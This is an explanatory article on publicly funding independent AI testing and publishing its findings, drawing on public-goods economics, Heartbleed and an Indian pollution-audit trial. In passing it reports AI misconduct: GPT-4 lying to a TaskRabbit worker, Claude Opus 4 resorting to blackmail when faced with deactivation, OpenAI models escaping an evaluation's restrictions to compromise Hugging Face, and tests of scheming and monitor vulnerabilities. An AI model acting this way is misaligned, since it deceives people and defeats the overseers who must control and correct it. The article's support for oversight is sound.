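# Public funding for independent testing of AI systems, and whether its findings should be published

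## What independent testing of AI systems is, and the proposal to subsidise it

Independent testing of an AI system means that people outside the company that built it examine the system or the company. They look for flaws, meaning properties of the system that can cause harm, such as a security hole that lets an intruder in or a chatbot's tendency to give bad mental-health advice. Developers also test their own products, usually with much better access to them, but outsiders bring different expertise and, ideally, have no stake in the release date.

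Only a few dozen organisations worldwide test AI systems independently, Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Their work was little known until the summer of 2026, when AI systems broke into outside computers while their developers were testing or training them, and the largest American developers promised to admit outside evaluators. Nobody has settled how to fund the work. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

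One proposal is that governments should pay independent auditors, red-teamers and incident investigators to examine widely used AI systems, because everyone benefits from what they find and no single company or customer has enough reason to pay for it alone. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a version of this in which standing public institutes, modelled on the UK's National Physical Laboratory, would publish regular reports and be legally insulated from the companies whose systems they test. The proposal combines public funding with publication of the findings, and a person can support either without the other.

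### What testers do

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Typically the tester gives the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. TIME's *Beth Barnes* describes an early example involving GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The model hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a visual impairment. The experiment showed that GPT-4 could produce such a lie during a task, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Evaluators still struggle to answer that second question. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much beyond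 the specific settings of a test.

Developers can act on test results before they release a system. If the system is very good at hacking or biology, the company may add safeguards so that it declines requests from the general public in those areas. If it lies or does things nobody told it to do, the company may disclose the behaviour or postpone the launch. After the fixes, the system is tested again.

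Red-teaming is an adversarial search for ways a system can fail or be used for harm. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave several models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to deactivate the model and was having an affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts that the researchers set out to make a model commit blackmail, tried repeatedly, and closed off its other options. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Such a result proves that a failure is possible under pressure but gives very little evidence of how often it happens.

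Red-teamers do not have to be engineers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a framework for testing accessibility that would include disability rights advocates and people with disabilities on the red team, since they know where a product is likely to fail them.

An audit checks a developer's systems and practices against stated claims or standards and ends in a judgement. Financial auditing is the precedent. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine a company's information security, the systems it runs only in-house and how it makes safety decisions, as well as the products it sells. As an early example, they cite a review by METR, a testing non-profit, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. They count this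 review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance, at which the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an Illinois law enacted in July 2026 will require large developers of the most capable systems to undergo an audit every year from 2028.

An incident investigation takes place after something has gone wrong. The investigator works out what the system did, how it was able to do it and what might have prevented the harm. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models got round the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. In August, METR published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved and reasoned.

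Testers can do any of this work on a model alone or on a product in a particular setting. The choice matters because one firm may use a model to screen job applicants while another uses it to draft emails. Kalkar and colleagues think only the job screening may call for an outside check.

### Who the testers are

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort testers by their distance from the developer. First-party testing is done by the developer itself. For instance, OpenAI ran an internal benchmark of computer use that measured the share of misaligned outcomes, roughly cases where the system did what it should not have done. That share fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra. Anyone reading those figures has to trust OpenAI's choice of test. Readers also have some reason to be cautious about what developers choose to report, since *Who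 Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found their reporting weak in the very areas where bad results could damage their reputation or attract a regulator.

In second-party testing, the developer hires a contractor to test its system. Third-party testers have no contract with the developer. A university researcher who probes a chatbot through an ordinary account is a third party and, unlike the contractor, risks an account ban or legal action, because a company's terms of service may prohibit techniques such as automated data collection. Longpre and Appel therefore ask developers for a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from both. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also favours safe harbours.

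Real organisations often sit between these positions. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their staff, though the companies let it use their products without charging for all the computing power. It also tests unreleased models, which it can do only with permission. METR has disclosed that these arrangements give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. The proposal needs a strict definition of an independent tester, which many third parties would not meet: a person or body outside the developer whose funding, access and right to publish do not depend on what the tester finds.

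In late 2026 the main testers are these:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that a former OpenAI researcher founded, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities such as deceiving people, copying themselves or evading shutdown.
- Apollo Research is a third-party evaluation organisation whose chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that external deployment is no longer the important barrier for harm. Some evaluators accordingly want to test models during training.
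- Transluce, a research non-profit, also supplies the chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group.
- Government institutes include the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both of which have tested models before release. Kenya has one too, with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes.
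- Companies range from the consultancy Accenture, which is to place evaluators inside Anthropic, to Scale AI, which announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that it would develop tests jointly with the American government institute.
- Academics work mostly from public access, and together with non-profits they do much of the testing for social effects.

### Closed models, open models and the audience for a finding

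An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Customers like open-weight models because they can run them on their own machines, adapt them to special tasks and spend less.

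An outside tester sees only a closed model's answers unless the developer grants more access, and Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get no better access than an ordinary user. A developer can grant deeper access without handing over the model file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records broad academic agreement that secure facilities can allow closer scrutiny with limited risk to security. With an open model, the tester can inspect the weights without asking the developer, but not the training process or the company's internal decisions. The developer of a closed model can repair it for all users at once, whereas nobody can recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

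Testers who find a flaw have to decide whom to tell. If they tell only the developer, it can work on a fix without alerting potential attackers, but users and every other company whose system has the same weakness also remain unaware. Longpre and Appel stress the problem for other companies, because flaws in one general-purpose system often turn up in similar ones.

A finding could also go to a wider group of people who can act on it. Longpre and Appel propose a coordination centre that would send reports to affected developers, hosting services and government agencies, and only later to the public. Kalkar and colleagues would vary the content by reader. The company and an oversight body would get the full report, standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous patterns drawn from many evaluations, and everyone else would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall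 result and its limits.

Attackers can read published findings too. Full disclosure means publishing immediately, without first giving the developer time to fix the problem. Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer privately and publishing after a fix or a deadline. In either case, the tester can report that a safeguard fails but withhold the details that would let a reader reproduce the harm, although a vaguer report gives other testers less to check.

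### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the proposal rests on five premises.

1. Findings about AI systems are public goods, and without public support there will be too few of them.
2. Testers who depend on developers for pay or access are biased or constrained.
3. Public money would yield more findings, and better ones.
4. Publishing those findings helps defenders more than attackers.
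5. Paying for testing and publishing the results does more good for its cost than restricting the release of open-weight models.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. Someone who thinks publishing the findings is dangerous can still want governments to pay testers and share the results only with developers and a trusted group. Someone can also accept the first four premises but prefer to spend the effort on open-weight releases.

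People who expect a market for audits to develop would dispute the claim of a shortage in premise 1. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers have a private reason to pay for rigorous audits, because passing one gives them an advantage with government buyers, regulated industries and insurers. They dissent only in part, since they also want public policy to strengthen those incentives.

Some developers dispute Premise 2. They maintain that evaluators can do honest work inside their companies, and they tend to favour their own oversight plans. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said in the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". President Trump has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Some testers would also object. METR, for example, acknowledges the influence of its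 ties to the companies but says that it keeps control of its research methods.

Even people who want much more testing disagree about the role of public money. Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay instead of taxpayers, through compulsory fees into a common fund that neither the companies nor the testers control. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the auditing themselves, which leaves open whether governments should pay others to do it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* argues more narrowly that project grants can fund a good evaluation but cannot sustain a permanent team.

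A more basic doubt about premise 3 is whether the findings are sound. Researchers test models for "scheming", or secretly pursuing their own aims. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdote and lacking control conditions. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, took this as proof of a flawed method, and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most papers on such tests lack basic rigour. If these critics are right, a subsidy might only fund more weak tests. The researchers who run these tests reply that extreme cases help to identify real dangers.

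The people most likely to reject premise 4 are those who already withhold findings. Developers withhold details of how someone might misuse their systems to make chemical or biological weapons, arguing that publication would itself assist misuse. Longpre and Appel favour eventual publication, but they warn that reporting a flaw before it is fixed is riskier when many systems share it.

Advocates of limits on open-weight models would reject premise 5. They can argue that if nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release, any later finding comes too late, and the money would be better spent preventing the release. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a critic of concentrated corporate power, sees a conflict of interest in the wider safety debate. He told Tom's Hardware that many of the worries are "very genuinely held", but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are also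 commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals, many of them Chinese developers of open-weight models. Trump, who has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax", would presumably see little need for either policy.

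## In what sense safety testing is a public good

Premise 1 is that findings about AI systems are public goods, so a market left to itself will produce too few of them. Versions of this claim had appeared by the summer of 2026. In *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, published by the American policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Aaron Dorshow calls "assurance science" a "collective good", by which he means research into how AI systems work and how to make them reliable, not audits of particular systems. *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), which the Paris Peace Forum wrote with the French AI safety centre CeSIA, calls trusted evidence about AI-enabled hacking "a public good worth funding together". Whether the claim also covers an ordinary product test depends mostly on who can see the result.

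Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich, and excludable if its owner can turn away people who have not paid. A private good is both rival and excludable, while a public good is neither. A club good, such as a subscription database, is excludable but not rival.

### What comes out of a test

Suppose a tester discovers that a popular chatbot gives wrong advice about drug doses and posts the result online. The published finding is a public good because a hospital, a regulator and a rival developer can all read it without preventing the others from doing so, and the tester cannot charge any of them. A shared method, such as a written procedure for checking medical advice that any laboratory can copy, is also a public good. Test questions fit the description less well, because developers may train later models on published questions, intentionally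 or not, which makes the test less informative for the next person.

If the tester sends the result only to five developers who paid for it, the result is a club good. If the tester signs a confidentiality agreement and reports to one developer, the result is in practice a private good. Many other people could still use the information, but the agreement prevents the tester from sharing it.

The public-good argument therefore supports a subsidy only to the extent that someone releases the results or uses them on the public's behalf. Results can benefit the public even if they stay secret. Under an American executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency measures the hacking abilities of the most capable models in a classified process and shares its findings only as appropriate, according to the Paris Peace Forum. A clearinghouse launched under the same order coordinates the repair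 of software flaws in critical infrastructure. If a secret test result leads to a repair in a hospital's network, the patients benefit. But if a government pays for a confidential report and the developer files it away, taxpayers have paid for a private service to the developer.

The work that goes into a finding is rival, meaning that time spent on one task is unavailable for another, even when the finding can be shared freely. Gates, Tridgell and colleagues draw this distinction for open-source software in *Funding Europe's Open Digital Infrastructure*. Following Nadia Eghbal, they treat code as shareable but its maintainers' attention as exhaustible. The same limit applies to both testers and developers in AI testing. A tester who spends a month on one model cannot spend it on another, and the developer's staff have limited hours in which to read reports and fix problems. Extra money for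 testers helps less if the developer's staff have no time to act on the findings.

### Why nobody buys the test

When someone buys a private good, she compares its price with what it is worth to her. With a public good everybody uses the same unit, so the benefits add up. The economist Paul Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount is

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where each MB is the marginal benefit, meaning what one more unit is worth to one person, and MC is the marginal cost of producing that unit. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* derive the condition for two people, Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat. They should take a bigger flat as long as the extra space is worth more to the two of them together than it costs, even if neither would pay for it alone. Applied to testing, the rule is to keep adding tests until the next one is worth to everyone together just what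 it costs.

The same rule covers goods that only one person values. *Pure and Impure Public Goods* points out that everyone else's benefit then counts as zero in the sum, so the rule gives the same answer as an ordinary market. A confidential report that helps only the client is one such good, and the client can pay for it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $2m test would reveal a flaw shared by five developers' systems. The result would be worth $0.6m to each developer and $10m in total to their users. No developer would buy the test alone, because it would spend $2m to gain $0.6m. The users might be ten million people who would each gain a dollar, and they have no practical way to pool the money.

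The five developers could split the cost at $0.4m each, leaving each with a net gain of $0.2m. But if the result is going to be public anyway, each developer does better by letting the others pay. Four could still fund the test, since each would pay $0.5m for a benefit of $0.6m. If two refuse, the remaining three would each have to pay about $0.67m, which is more than the benefit, so the agreement would fail.

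They can avoid this by keeping the result among themselves, so that a company that does not pay does not see it. The value of the test then depends on how far the result travels:

| Who gets the result | Total benefit | Benefit minus the $2m cost |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | $0.6m | −$1.4m |
| All five developers | $3m | $1m |
| All five developers and the users | $13m | $11m |

Users gain when a developer quietly fixes the flaw, even if they can't read the result. The table leaves out this gain, so it understates the value of private testing. It also leaves out attackers. If publication helped them do more than $10m of extra damage, it would be better to keep the result among the developers.

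Even so, a developers' club buys too little testing. If the test cost $4m instead of $2m, the club would turn it down because its members gain only $3m, and everyone together would lose a net benefit of $9m. A government could pay for the test with taxes, but taxes have other costs. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, notes that the simple rule of adding up benefits assumes that taxes do not distort people's choices. If raising $2m did another $0.5m of damage elsewhere in the economy, the test would have to be worth at least $2.5m. This test is worth far more than that, but one whose benefits barely exceed its price might not be worth funding.

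A tester who finds a flaw may struggle to sell the finding, for reasons Arrow (1962) explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. A buyer does not know what information is worth until she has it, and by then she has no need to pay. She can also copy it at almost no cost and pass it on. Legal protection only partly helps, because people tend to reveal information by using it. An extra reader costs nothing, so the efficient price is zero, but a price of zero gives nobody a reason to do the research. Arrow concluded that a free-enterprise economy will probably invest too little in research. In an ideal socialist economy, he wrote, the reward for invention would be separate from any charge to its users, as it is on a small scale when the government pays for a test and publishes the results.

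The difficulty of valuing information before seeing it is smaller when a developer commissions a test. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that a buyer can know beforehand whether information is relevant to her, but may doubt whether the seller can obtain it and will disclose it reliably. A developer that orders a test of its own model knows that the result will concern it, but may struggle to judge the tester's skill. This explains why a market for commissioned tests can exist, but it doesn't give the developer a reason to pay for the benefit to anyone else.

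### Heartbleed and the money that followed

The best-known precedent in software is OpenSSL, a free code library that websites and phones use to encrypt their traffic. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL disclosed on 7 April 2014, let attackers obtain private keys and passwords remotely. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that the flaw exposed 24% to 55% of popular websites that encrypted their traffic. OpenSSL was also the default encryption library in Android, and manufacturers shipped more than a billion Android devices that year.

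OpenSSL had no full-time developers. The foundation that raised money for it received about $2,000 a year in donations and earned the rest from support contracts and consulting. Its total revenue never exceeded $1m a year, according to a statement by its president, Steve Marquess, in *Economics of Free Software* (2014). In the week after the Heartbleed bug became public, about two hundred people donated a total of about $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10. In eWeek's *Will Open-Source Money Prevent the Next Heartbleed?*, Marquess called this "nowhere near enough" to staff such a complex and critical product.

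Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies gave larger sums through the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a new fund for neglected open-source projects. It had raised about $5.5m in commitments over three years, according to eWeek (2015). The Linux Foundation (2014), which hosted the initiative, announced that the fund would pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit. Donations paid for two more developers. eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* reported that the fund would not disclose OpenSSL's share, so outsiders cannot work out what each repaired flaw cost.

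Walden found that the number of code changes per month tripled by the end of 2016. Between 2014 and 2016 the project reported 91 vulnerabilities, or about 30 a year, compared with four a year before Heartbleed. Only five of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed. The rest were already there, and few had been reported earlier because hardly anybody was looking.

It is hard to say how much of this the money bought, because attention increased at the same time. Before Heartbleed, 51 people had contributed code, compared with 554 in the years after. Google's free automated testing service found some of the flaws. The audit that the fund commissioned contributed little by this measure, since only one vulnerability report credits the audit team. A later audit by another group was more useful, finding two flaws in a new version that the developers fixed before release.

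Google also responded to Heartbleed by making its own version of OpenSSL for Android and Chrome. A very large user sometimes has enough reason to pay alone, which counts against the strongest form of premise 1. But most projects have no such user looking after them. A writer in ACM Queue complained that the money arrived only after the flaw had caused havoc, and that OpenSSL's rescue did not mean all was well elsewhere. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *The Sovereign Tech Fellowship* (2025) cites a survey of more than 500 maintainers, conducted ten years after Heartbleed, which found that one in three received no pay and another 30% earned too little from the work to live on.

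Public money played a separate, smaller part. Gates and colleagues report that the European Commission responded to Heartbleed by allocating €1m in 2014 and a further €850,000 for 2017 to 2020. Most of this went on rewards for people who report flaws and on software that EU institutions use widely. Germany went further in October 2022 with the Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays maintainers directly to look after basic components. According to Groh and Krakenbürger's *The Sovereign Tech Fund*, the fund invested more than €23.5m in over 60 technologies over two years.

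Gates and colleagues consider the German fund a success and want a European version with at least €350m over seven years. Their study is advocacy, partly funded by the software-hosting company GitHub, and there is little evidence yet of how much the German money has improved safety. The Sovereign Tech Fund's *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase*, for instance, relies on the fund's own experience and interviews with six of the nine projects it paid. Heartbleed is good evidence that a public good on which much of the internet depends can go without funding for years, but much weaker evidence that governments would have done better.

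### Would developers pay anyway?

Developers already have selfish reasons to pay for testing. Scandals drive customers away, lawsuits can end in damages, and an insurer may want to see an audit before it sells them a policy. If these pressures are strong enough, the shortage in premise 1 disappears.

Liability could in principle give a developer enough reason to pay for the test itself. In the example above, suppose the users' $10m is harm they would suffer if nobody found the flaw, split equally among the five developers' customers. If courts made each developer pay for all of its customers' harm, the test would be worth $2.6m to each of them, and any one would buy it alone. If courts made developers pay for less than 70% of that harm, none would buy it alone. Actual liability may well fall short, because a victim has to notice the harm, trace it to a particular system and win the case.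 Even a developer that expects to pay in full has no reason to publish what it learns, and its lawyers may prefer that it keep no written record.

Insurance can weaken or strengthen a developer's incentive to test. Arrow observed that a fire policy makes the owner less motivated to prevent fires, and that insurers compensate by making the customer bear part of the loss. An AI insurer could do the same or insist on tests. An insurer that covered all five developers might buy the $2m test itself, since it would collect the savings from all of them. It would still have little reason to share the result with another insurer's customers.

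Private funding can be large and still leave shared needs unmet. According to Gates and colleagues, organisations contribute about $1.7bn a year to open-source projects, mainly through their employees' time, yet libraries that many firms rely on go without support because no single firm sees them as its responsibility. In AI testing, shared methods and comparisons between rival products are probably neglected in the same way. A developer has much more reason to pay for a test that will reassure its own customers than for one that might show a competitor's product to be safer.

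One worry about public funding is that it will crowd out private money by merely replacing it. The public gains nothing if a government pays for a confidential test that the developer would have bought anyway. If the government pays for a test that the five developers would have bought as a club, it still replaces their $2m, but users can now see the result too. The risk of crowding out is therefore lowest for work that developers would not fund or would not publish.

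ARI asserts that funding from the National Institutes of Health, the American agency for medical research, increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. This is only loosely relevant to audits, because a biotechnology company can patent a drug it develops from public research, which gives it a reason to invest more. A published safety test gives an AI developer no such right, and the developer may instead cancel a test it had planned.

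### Whether governments would spend the money well

A market failure does not prove that governments will do better. A public body may buy partly for itself, as the EU does when it chooses software that its own institutions use. The cost of testing a new model is also hard to predict. Arrow noted that governments often pay contractors their costs plus a fee in such cases, and that these contracts are notorious for their bad effects on incentives.

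Delay may be the bigger problem. The Paris Peace Forum argues that research into AI and hacking is limited less by a shortage of money than by how funders allocate it. Public research funders usually invite proposals once a year and review them in several stages. Even at an American philanthropy, a representative said, five months from the call for proposals to payment was probably the best case. By comparison, government evaluators cut their estimate of the doubling time for AI's hacking ability from eight months to 4.7 within three months. Some researchers said that the threats they had planned to study were out of date before the project began.

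Careful review does not reliably pick the right projects either. The white paper cites research in which two reviewers of the same proposal agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. It mentions remedies, such as drawing lots among proposals that pass a quality threshold, but reports no sign that anyone has tried them in this field. These problems are reasons to design a subsidy carefully, and perhaps to keep it small at first, but they do not make the users' benefit in the example any easier for a private party to capture.

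The tests may not be ready. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, writes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that "the tests don't exist yet." She accepts that red-teaming teaches people a great deal about a model, but says nobody can tell when they have tested enough to call it safe. The Paris Peace Forum likewise describes tests of hacking ability as stylised exercises that models soon master, and says there is no agreed standard for what counts as adequate evidence.

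How much this matters depends on how often tests go wrong. A $2m test that has some chance of producing the $13m finding, and is otherwise worthless, is worth paying for if that chance is above roughly 15%. The chance has to be higher if a bad test can falsely reassure people into trusting a system they should not. If testing methods are very unreliable, it makes more sense to pay for better ones than for hundreds of audits. Better methods are public goods as long as the people who develop them share them. ARI's position is close to this, since it asks Congress to fund research.

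Hadfield would instead have the government set the standard of acceptable risk and license private verifiers to check the most powerful models against it. She expects this to attract investment and talent to the missing science. It may, but a verifier that invents a better test has the same reason as any inventor to keep it from competitors, so her plan would probably still need some public money for methods that everyone can use.

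## What makes a tester independent

More money for testing will not help much if testers are not free to report bad results. Under Premise 2, testers who depend on developers for pay or access are biased or constrained. A developer can influence a tester by paying for the work, choosing who does it, controlling access, and deciding what the tester may publish.

The strict definition of an independent tester covers funding, access and the right to publish. The choice of tester also matters, because a tester paid a flat fee this year might still lose next year's contract over its findings. Venkatasubramanian, the Brown University computer scientist, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

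Different people held these powers in four arrangements that existed in 2026:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No agreed standard yet |
| METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | METR | OpenAI | OpenAI | METR, but OpenAI could redact |
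| University researcher with an ordinary account | University or grant | The researcher | The developer, through its terms of service | The researcher, at some legal risk |
| US government testing centre | Taxpayers | The government | Developers, voluntarily | The government |

Anthropic said publicly that it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent. In the long term, it would prefer pooled or government funding. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it worked at OpenAI's invitation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

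None of this proves that anybody softened a report, since a developer may never use its influence and a tester may ignore it. But someone reading a favourable report usually can't tell whether the system is safe or the tester was lenient. To find out, someone without the same incentives has to repeat the measurement, as economists have done with factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat trial

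Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

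Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool they had raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, called back-checks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

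The fee mattered because competition had driven the usual price so low. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent the colleges to check a sample of plants under the old system. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Many of these false readings were just under the limit. The new system cut false reports of this kind by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firms reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement cannot be explained by more honest auditors joining the new system.

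Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread). Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The trial can't establish that auditors should never take money from the firms they audit, because every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together, with the accuracy bonus added in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own, but they could not separate the effects of the other parts.

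They also had reasons to think the parts would work badly alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor expects 300,000 rupees of future profit and would lose all of it if the regulator caught it falsifying a report. If back-checks expose one false report in five, each false report costs the auditor 60,000 rupees on average, and a plant would have to offer more than that to buy one. Without back-checks, the auditor would risk almost nothing, so a small bribe would be enough no matter who paid the official fee. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in extra business to offset the risk of getting caught.

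Research on credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This correlation fits premise 2, but companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ from the rest in other ways.

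### What carries over to AI

The comparison with auditing applies most easily to incentives. An AI tester who hopes to be invited back has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who hopes for another contract.

The usual safeguards may not be enough to make a tester independent. Under its old system, Gujarat certified auditors, could strike off those who filed false reports, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but auditors still falsified readings. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI evaluators, including rotation, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with a company it has assessed. Gujarat's experience suggests that such rules are weak while the company still picks and pays its own auditor. The new Illinois law may repeat this mistake by requiring large developers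 to "annually retain a third party" for their audits, which leaves the hiring to them.

Back-checks are harder to copy in AI testing. Two teams can measure sulphur dioxide at the same chimney with the same equipment, but no comparable instrument exists for measuring a model's tendency to deceive people. Two competent teams may disagree because they asked the model different questions. A second tester could still rerun the first one's tests on the same version of the model, which would expose invented or selective results but not a badly designed test.

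Random assignment requires testers who can replace one another. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, all certified for the same job. Many AI testing organisations are specialists, so a lottery might assign hacking experts to test an AI system's medical advice. Drawing lots within each speciality would avoid this, but some specialities may have only one or two candidates.

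A Gujarat plant could not lawfully refuse its audit. The state could close a plant that refused, or cut off its water and electricity. Most testing inside AI companies is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the tester it is randomly assigned can cancel the test.

The Gujarat trial is also weak evidence for publishing test findings. Auditors sent their reports to the regulator, and the plants presumably cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on more reliable information. The results are therefore consistent with keeping AI findings confidential, as long as the findings go to a body that can impose penalties.

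Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The size of the effect seems especially unlikely to transfer. The Gujarat auditors sold a cheap document that their clients needed for legal reasons, whereas many AI testers are non-profits or academics who want to find problems. There is no particular reason to expect that 29% of AI testers' favourable findings are false, or that changing who pays would remove 80% of the errors.

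### Testing without an invitation

A tester who uses a public product does not need the developer to choose or pay her, but she still risks an account ban or a lawsuit. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour to protect researchers from both. They argued that terms of service meant to deter misuse also deter honest research, because both can involve trying to get round a model's safeguards. Some companies offered special access programmes for researchers, but they chose whom to admit.

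An attacker could claim to be a researcher to get the protection of a safe harbour. Charnock and colleagues want contracts with invited evaluators to include a legal safe harbour too, but it would protect testers only while they follow agreed methods and stay within the agreed scope. Uninvited testers could face a similar condition, such as having to report a flaw privately before telling anyone else.

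Legal protection for testers still depends mostly on which companies volunteer it. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, advises organisations to treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and to promise not to sue. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report security flaws, issued a framework for AI research in 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to exempt it from terms of service that would otherwise forbid it. The promise covers only that company's own systems.

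American copyright law creates a separate risk because it forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted software. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. In 2024 the Office recommended against it, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the copyright rule. If so, an exemption would not have stopped a developer from closing a tester's account, and testers would still need the developer's promise not to do so.

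Even a complete safe harbour would not give the tester deeper access to a closed model. An open-weight model largely removes the risk of losing an account, because the developer cannot cut off a tester who runs her own copy.

### Testing by invitation

For several years, developers have let outsiders test some unreleased models. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4 and describes the work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. Testers usually access the model through a programming interface, so they learn little about how the company uses AI internally.

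In March 2026 METR tried a closer form of access at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues call it an embedded assessment, in which the evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR judged that some would have been very hard to notice without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

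The pilot was a single engagement, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may be more willing to arrange such one-off reviews when it expects a good result. They prefer a continuous presence, which would also let the evaluator check whether the company's fixes still work after its systems change. But evaluators who share an office with the company's staff for months may become friends with them, which could weaken their independence. The paper suggests that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review the embedded team's findings.

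In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access". The team would get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to follow Anthropic's lead, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

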